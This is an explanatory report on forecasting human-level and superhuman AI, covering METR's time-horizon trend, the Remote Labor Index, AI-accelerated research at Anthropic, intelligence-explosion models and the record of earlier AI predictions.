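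Lewis (2026) takes the worry further in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, one needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI ability has this property. If he is right, a steady trend in time horizons still describes tasks of certain lengths and can still predict when AI will manage longer tasks of the same kind, but it doesn't show that general ability is growing at that rate, or at any rate one could state.

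ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. Every version changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time is less affected because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by five to eight months. An error that grew with task length would make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

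Nobody can tell from the graph when the trend will end. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve would also fit, since its first half looks exponential, but until growth slows, the data provide almost no evidence of where it would level off.

### Work without an answer key

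METR's original tasks are unusual because a computer can check the answers. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on a fourth test, which reinforcement learning had not focused on, but it had only a year of earlier data, too little to rule out an acceleration.

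Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and in another they graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks of this kind, a doubling time for that improvement is hard to estimate.

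The gap looks bigger in figures from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to models. He estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks were 33 to 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

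Naam's comparison is indirect, because his METR figures are converted from an index that combines many benchmarks rather than measured by METR. Employees also know their own projects, so they would finish the same work faster than METR's contractors, which makes it count as a shorter task. Critics have also pointed out that some requests may be impossible. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for can't be done as stated, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any task length. These objections could explain part of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

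The projected date for reaching a horizon of one working month depends heavily on the starting point. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026 gives November 2029 instead of April 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the same start gives March 2032. Naam also reports a conversion that puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which gives July 2027 with a four-month doubling time. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly than on METR's tasks, even the latest of these dates is too early.

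A smaller trial by the research group Epoch AI is consistent with Naam's figures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Whole paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours.

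In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress on work that people pay for, much of it visual and hard to check automatically. It is evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code. But the scores also confirm that a time horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person a week, yet it failed on about four in five of these projects, most of which take much less time.

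Two scores can't establish a trend, but they can show how a forecaster might project one. A percentage can't keep multiplying by sixteen, so the natural choice is an S-shaped curve, along which the odds of success grow by the same factor each month. The odds rose from about 1:39 to 7:10 in thirteen months. At that rate, the score would reach 90% around September 2027. This assumes that the remaining projects are just harder versions of the ones AI has already completed. If many of them depend on some ability that agents lack, such as noticing that a rendered room looks wrong, the curve could flatten well before then.

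Even a score of 100% on this test would leave much of remote work unmeasured. The agents got a complete brief and delivered one result, whereas a freelancer normally talks to the client, works out what they want and revises the job after complaints.

### Consistency and perception

*Humanity's First Exam*, the set of elementary questions described earlier, suggests that AI models' mistakes are concentrated in certain groups of questions rather than spread at random. To pass a group of four related questions, a model had to give sixteen correct answers. The best five models got about 97% right on a single try. If their mistakes were random, they would have passed only 61% of groups, but they passed 86%.

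The models get the same questions wrong repeatedly and answer most others correctly every time. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks had the same pattern. A person can usually fix a careless slip by checking, but a model that cannot see which mugs have steam rising from them will probably get the answer wrong again, however long it reasons.

The exam's designers argue that most benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst matters for forecasting because one weak ability can spoil a long task that depends on it. But failures concentrated in one ability may be easier to fix than random ones, since developers can identify that ability and train the model on it. The exam can't show how common such weaknesses are in ordinary work because of how the researchers chose the questions.

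### Learning on the job

Of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, METR's tasks mainly test reasoning, problem solving and planning. They test learning and memory only within a single task. An agent attempts each task six times but starts from scratch each time, so it learns nothing from earlier attempts. A person doing the same job for the sixth time would be much faster, and would be better at similar jobs a year later.

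Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this missing ability is the essential one. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate people, not to find out what works. They learn to predict what a person would say next, but they don't predict what will happen in the world and correct themselves when they're wrong. Sutton also said that they have no real goal, so nothing makes one action better than another. Animals learn from the results of their own actions throughout their lives, and he thinks that anyone who understood how a squirrel does this would be most of the way to understanding a human mind. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, because they won't depend on a limited supply of human writing.

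Experiments support part of this. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and his colleagues trained standard neural networks on a long series of new tasks. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than much simpler ones. But the researchers prevented this by continually resetting a few of the least-used units, which suggests that engineers can solve the problem without abandoning neural networks.

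Language models no longer only imitate people, because developers also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. This training gives the models something like the goal that Sutton said they lacked, and it has produced many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. It is a form of learning from experience, although the learning stops, or at least pauses, when the company releases the model.

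Long tasks also require temporary learning. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that finishes a week's worth of such work must be using what it learned along the way. It can do this by rereading the record of its work, without any change to the model itself. Agents can also save notes to files and consult them in later sessions, which gives them a kind of lasting memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than a model can keep in view at once, so a system can build on an enormous body of its own earlier work if that work is in writing.

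Patel doubts that written notes are enough. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student a page of instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. Much of what an experienced employee knows is similarly hard to write down, such as which colleague's warnings to take seriously. Notes only partly make up for the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

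How much this delays human-level AI depends on whether workarounds are good enough. Kokotajlo suggests frequently retraining the system on what all its deployed copies have learned. Each copy would then have experience that no single employee could match, though it would always be somewhat out of date. That might be enough for AI research, where much of the work leaves a written record. A better test than any of those above would be to put a system in one job for six months and compare its improvement, if any, with a new employee's.

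### Dealing with people and the physical world

Most jobs involve dealing with other people, which METR gives as one reason why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. METR's tasks don't involve persuading colleagues or calming customers. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out nearly all such interaction, so the fastest-rising scores provide little evidence about AI's social skills.

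METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete, based on the time it takes people, but the main set of tasks includes no physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving cars and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in those areas too, but their lengths were very different, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the work that people pay for. Robots' slow progress at grasping suggests that AI is furthest behind people in physical skill, partly because the internet holds a vast amount of text and code to learn from but no comparable record of how objects feel to handle. High-level machine intelligence includes manual work, so forecasters can't predict when it will arrive by extending METR's trend.

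## From human-level to superhuman: AI that speeds up AI research

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, so AI could take over that research long before it can do every physical job. The gap between human-level and superhuman AI might then be much shorter than the decades most surveyed researchers expect, because AI would be doing the research needed to close it.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a short gap between human-level and superhuman AI. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

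His argument gives a reason why improvement would continue without people, but not why it would be explosive. Each machine would be a better researcher than the one before, but it would also be harder to improve, because its designers would already have made the easy improvements. The pace depends on which effect is larger.

### The feedback in a simple model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. In the model, *S* = *R*^*r*, where *r* is the return to research. Doubling the accumulated research doubles *S* if *r* is 1, multiplies it by 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and multiplies it by only 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

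Once AI does all the research, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*, since software that is twice as good gets through twice as much research a month on the same computers. The time that each doubling of *S* takes follows in three steps:

1. To double *S*, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). That is 1.8 if *r* is 1.2, and 2.7 if *r* is 0.7.
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last.
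3. The software doing this research is twice as good as it was one doubling earlier, so it works twice as fast. Dividing by two, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last, which is about 0.89 for *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7.

Small differences in *r* add up. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| Return to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
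|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3 years 8 months | 13 years |

When *r* is above 1, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 28 months in the first row, but real software would reach some limit before then. When *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Automation would still help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates after that.

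Nobody has a reliable value for *r*. It would be 2 if software became four times as good while accumulated research doubled, but research effort is very hard to count, since one good researcher may be worth ten others. Estimates from the history of particular kinds of software, such as chess programs and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1. They come from years when researchers had rapidly growing amounts of computing, so they may overstate what better software could achieve on a fixed number of chips. The value of *r* must also eventually fall as software approaches its limits.

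The model also doesn't specify how many doublings separate a human-level researcher from a superhuman one. With two or three doublings, the value of *r* hardly matters, but with twenty, *r* determines whether the transition takes a few years or centuries.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from AI.

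A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use the company's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

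The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. This matters because a company can use a model for its own research months before releasing it, and release dates alone would not show this early use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. METR did not request or receive access to these models.

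METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the rise in AECI since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
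| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in almost two. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. All these ratios also assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. Lewis says this isn't true of any measure of AI ability.

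METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution explained most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR understood that AI still could not make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

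Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said this evidence could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reasons for the 80% guess are also missing. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So the redacted evidence evidently doesn't settle the case, though it may strengthen it.

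Anthropic's estimate had been slightly lower. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two but acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based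 this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate takes three steps:

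1. AI improves through more training compute and through better software. Compute has not sped up, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If it supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because AI may be responsible for only part of the speed-up.
2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
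3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the new pace, each discovery takes more work, so the multiple today must be higher still, perhaps 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase in this sense to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way and duplicate work. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to her figure.

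Her estimate is demanding, because a tenfold gain requires AI to help with at least nine-tenths of a researcher's work. If AI left even a fifth of the work untouched, output could rise no more than fivefold, however much the rest sped up. The estimate is just about compatible with METR's finding that AI can't yet handle the most important parts alone, provided that people working with AI get through those parts much faster too.

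### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. It had already moved its dates both later and earlier since *AI 2027*. By December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder, an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), was mid-2032. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

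They first worked out how much AI itself had sped up progress, using METR's doubling and its 80% guess to get a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). They then used six methods to turn this and Anthropic's other figures into dates.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at choosing worthwhile experiments at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
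| Reports from staff | The gains in productivity that employees report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at its recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index speeds up research by a larger factor | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate without more computing | Some time in 2027 |
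| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's own model is right, in those runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The last method uses a model that the group runs many times with different settings. They kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

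The six methods give similar dates, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on figures from one company over about a year, so a mistake in those figures would shift several of the dates together. Most of the simple extrapolations also ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates are too late if that feedback is as strong as METR's assessment suggests. The dates are too early if Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary.

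Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model had the wrong settings or the wrong structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One clue is that in the median run that survived the filter, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026, which rarely happened so soon in the unfiltered model. Cotra's calculation is consistent with this, because the model predicted that AI would multiply researchers' work by two or three in 2026, which could not have produced anything like a doubling of progress.

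When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect its later predictions. Filtering assumes that the model was right and that an unlikely outcome occurred. The February date is therefore weaker evidence than the simple extrapolations, which at least don't depend on that model.

Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and both it and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their research.

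A SAR would be superhuman at one job, whereas top-expert-dominating AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give the latter a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software can keep accelerating its own improvement. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow human-level ones within two years. Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points, since most of those researchers expected human-level machines decades from now, after much slower progress than Anthropic's over the past year.

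The dates the AI Futures Project gave in November all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption could prove wrong, since the forecasters themselves want a pause and Amodei called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

AI may not have caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Progress across the industry had already sped up once, well before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

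In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that this earlier speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company's pace has doubled once, at different times, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year or more after OpenAI did.

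If so, METR's baseline consists of Anthropic's slow years, and its ratio of 1.9 includes a one-time gain. METR partly allows for this by accepting that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI explains most of the speed-up that remains today, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for this view, so outsiders can't check whether they address nostalgebraist's objection.

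A larger model could produce a similar pattern. Anthropic's biggest models were called Opus until it introduced a bigger family called Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted quite well. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope. But if there was a jump, a forecaster should extend only the slope, and 1.63 is noticeably less than 1.9.

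Time should help tell these explanations apart. A new training method or a bigger model raises the pace once, while feedback from AI should keep raising it. If the pace is still twice the old one in late 2027, that would fit nostalgebraist's explanation better than the AI Futures Project's.

### Computing power and experiments

Someone who has a good idea for improving AI still has to test it. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI may let a team write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running the experiment still takes chips, electricity and clean data. Researchers would then spend more of their time waiting for results.

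Davidson thinks METR's findings refute the strict version of this objection, that progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. If that were true, multiplying researchers' work without adding computing power would have achieved very little, yet Anthropic's pace has doubled. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will hold research back later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, which faster researchers can't replace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

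Davidson's reply works only if growth in the compute available for experiments has not also sped up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably has, because when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments.

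Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose software is now improving three times as fast as before. If computing for experiments had stayed the same, labour would have had to rise about 7.4-fold, or 3^(1/0.55). If computing rose in step with labour, each would have had to rise only threefold, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80% puts AI's share of the total acceleration at 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

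If the share were half, the AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 would fall to about 1.4. That would probably make its dates later, though still much earlier than most researchers expected in 2023. But Tadepalli's argument is mainly about incentives, and the extra computing may be partly due to AI, since there would have been less reason to buy it if researchers had had fewer ideas to test.

Better software can multiply research labour as soon as a company installs it, but more chips require money, factories and power stations. If software improves in the simple feedback model while the supply of chips stays fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that doubling *S* makes research only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. For *r* = 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times as long. The process would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8.

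That calculation assumes that software which is twice as good does twice as much research labour. Davidson infers from Anthropic's recent experience that modest improvements in AI have produced much larger gains in labour. If each doubling of *S* quadrupled the labour, each doubling at *r* = 1.2 would again take less time than the last, 0.83 times as long. The outcome depends on the product of several uncertain quantities. Davidson had updated "moderately" towards an intelligence explosion, but concluded that it still might or might not happen.

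### Easily checked tasks and reports from staff

METR's estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. A doubling on these tasks does not necessarily mean a doubling in the abilities that AI research requires. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

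Some AI research is easy to check. For example, a researcher can try a new training method on a small model and measure whether its predictions improve. This work suits AI well because AI can try thousands of such ideas. Deciding which result deserves an expensive full-scale run takes more judgement, as does noticing that everyone is working on the wrong problem. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to do this kind of work better than the best people, but Newsroom America reported that when models designed tests of AI for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

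The faster improvement in Anthropic's models may be mostly in what benchmarks can measure. If so, extrapolating it would show when AI will master benchmarks rather than when it will replace researchers. The improvement is still a good answer to the suspicion that AI's help is useless in practice, whatever kind of help Anthropic's researchers got.

Reports from staff are weaker evidence than benchmark scores. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Someone who finishes a task in an hour instead of a day may report a large gain, even if they would never have bothered with the task without AI.

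This criticism doesn't affect METR's estimate of a doubled pace, which comes from the index, but it undermines the AI Futures Project's extrapolation from staff reports. If employees exaggerate the gains, a SAR would come later than the mid-2028 date given by that extrapolation, which is already the latest on the list.

Faster programming also speeds up only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much more productive Anthropic's researchers are from how much more code they produce. If coding took half of their time before AI and the rest of their work stayed equally slow, even instantaneous coding could at most double their useful output. If the amount of code has grown far more than that, either AI has sped up the other work too or much of the extra code is worth little. A reader who commented on Kwa's post had seen the second happen on their own team, which could test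 more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

### Large jumps

Hanson has long argued, on different grounds, against a sudden intelligence explosion, in which a small team's AI discovers how to improve itself and within weeks becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. He argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people and that very large ones are rare, and he sees no sign that AI is unusual. If a mind's abilities come from a great many useful details, as he believes, no single discovery could supply most of what a superhuman mind needs.

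The history of deep learning mostly supports his view of jumps. Even the move to Mythos, if dprkay is right, was a modest step compared with the progress before and after it. But progress could also accelerate through a long series of small improvements, provided that AI found them faster and faster. In the feedback model with *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before, yet the tenth takes about a third as long as the first.

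Hanson also allows for acceleration across the whole economy. He points out that farming and then industry each made the world economy double many times faster than before, and he thinks another such change could cut the doubling time to months or less. But he doubts that one project could leave everyone else behind, because useful ideas spread and rivals copy them.

The record so far fits that view fairly well. OpenAI pulled ahead after its models sped up in 2024, and Anthropic had caught up within about two years. It is less clear whether rivals will keep catching up. Anthropic withheld most of METR's evidence because it might help other developers. And if AI makes most of a company's discoveries, fewer people will take knowledge of how those discoveries work to a competitor.

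## How earlier forecasts turned out

AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the late 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because no forecast can be proved too late until human-level AI arrives. Forecasts of smaller achievements, such as a chess title or a test score, can be wrong in either direction. The famous ones from the 1950s and 1960s were mostly too optimistic, while most from the past few years have been too cautious.

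### The pioneers

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of the best-known early predictions. The table lists the main ones, along with three that Hans Moravec made in his 1988 book *Mind Children* or around the time it was published.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | Nothing close; a computer first beat the champion in 1997 |
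| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1980 | Researchers had turned from general problem solvers to programs for single specialised jobs |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an explosion in science, at a guess in 1978 | 1978 | No explosion |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist within the century | 2000 | No machine had a person's general ability |
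| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Machines had mastered chess but not conversation |
| Moravec, 1988–89 | A supercomputer will match the brain's computing power in a little over twenty years | About 2010 | Supercomputers reached his figure by the early 2000s |
| Moravec, 1988–89 | Affordable general-purpose robots will be possible in about ten years | About 2000 | No such robots |
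| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years | 2038 | Not yet due |

Simon's second prediction, often dated 1965, is milder in context. He wrote that machines would be technologically capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but that people would keep the jobs in which their disadvantage was smallest. He expected these to be work in rough surroundings, some problem solving, and face-to-face service. He was separating what machines could do from what they would be used to do, as AI Impacts later asked its respondents to do. His view of employment was therefore more sensible than its reputation suggests, but his forecast of the technology was badly wrong.

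In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, sixteen years later. In 1965 he said only that one was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which put the machine twenty-four years away.

The most notorious forecast of the period may be a fabrication. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor and work out how to push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said his team had never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

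Lists of failed predictions tend to repeat such quotations without checking them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Minsky's but omits his denial. It also attributes to Moravec a prediction that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010, but in *After Life* (1989), which he adapted from his book, he expected only the hardware by then. In the book's opening line, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, he predicted robots with human intelligence by 2038.

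Moravec overestimated how quickly robots would advance. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he conceded that robotics had failed to live up to its predictions and said he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. In 2004, he compared the onboard computers of the self-navigating vehicles then in development to the brain of a guppy. Computing power had arrived earlier than forecast but the predicted robots had not appeared, which counts against dating AI by hardware alone.

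Moravec also offered an explanation for his elders' mistakes, in remarks published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He says that Simon, McCarthy and their followers thought they could get full intelligence by copying the conscious part of thought, when most of what makes people clever is unconscious and takes enormous computing power and knowledge. Some of their contemporaries suspected this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations and bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He thought these abilities might need a different sort of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function, as is broadly true of modern neural networks.

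Many of the pioneers' colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The median answer, between 1992 and 2022, was too early, but by much less than Simon's forecast. The largest group, which expected such computers after 2022, hasn't yet been proved wrong.

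According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. During the AI boom of the 1980s, companies focused on selling narrow "expert systems", such as one that configured computer orders. The common complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years is based largely on predictions by a few people in one period.

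### Ninety-five published dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked that complaint against a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

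That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether each person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala instead used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts trusting their intuition and outsiders relying on experts. Good, Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

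| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, although each is small. People who specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI) or futurism most often say "about twenty years", much as people who attended AGI conferences tended to give earlier dates in the surveys. The collection is also lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

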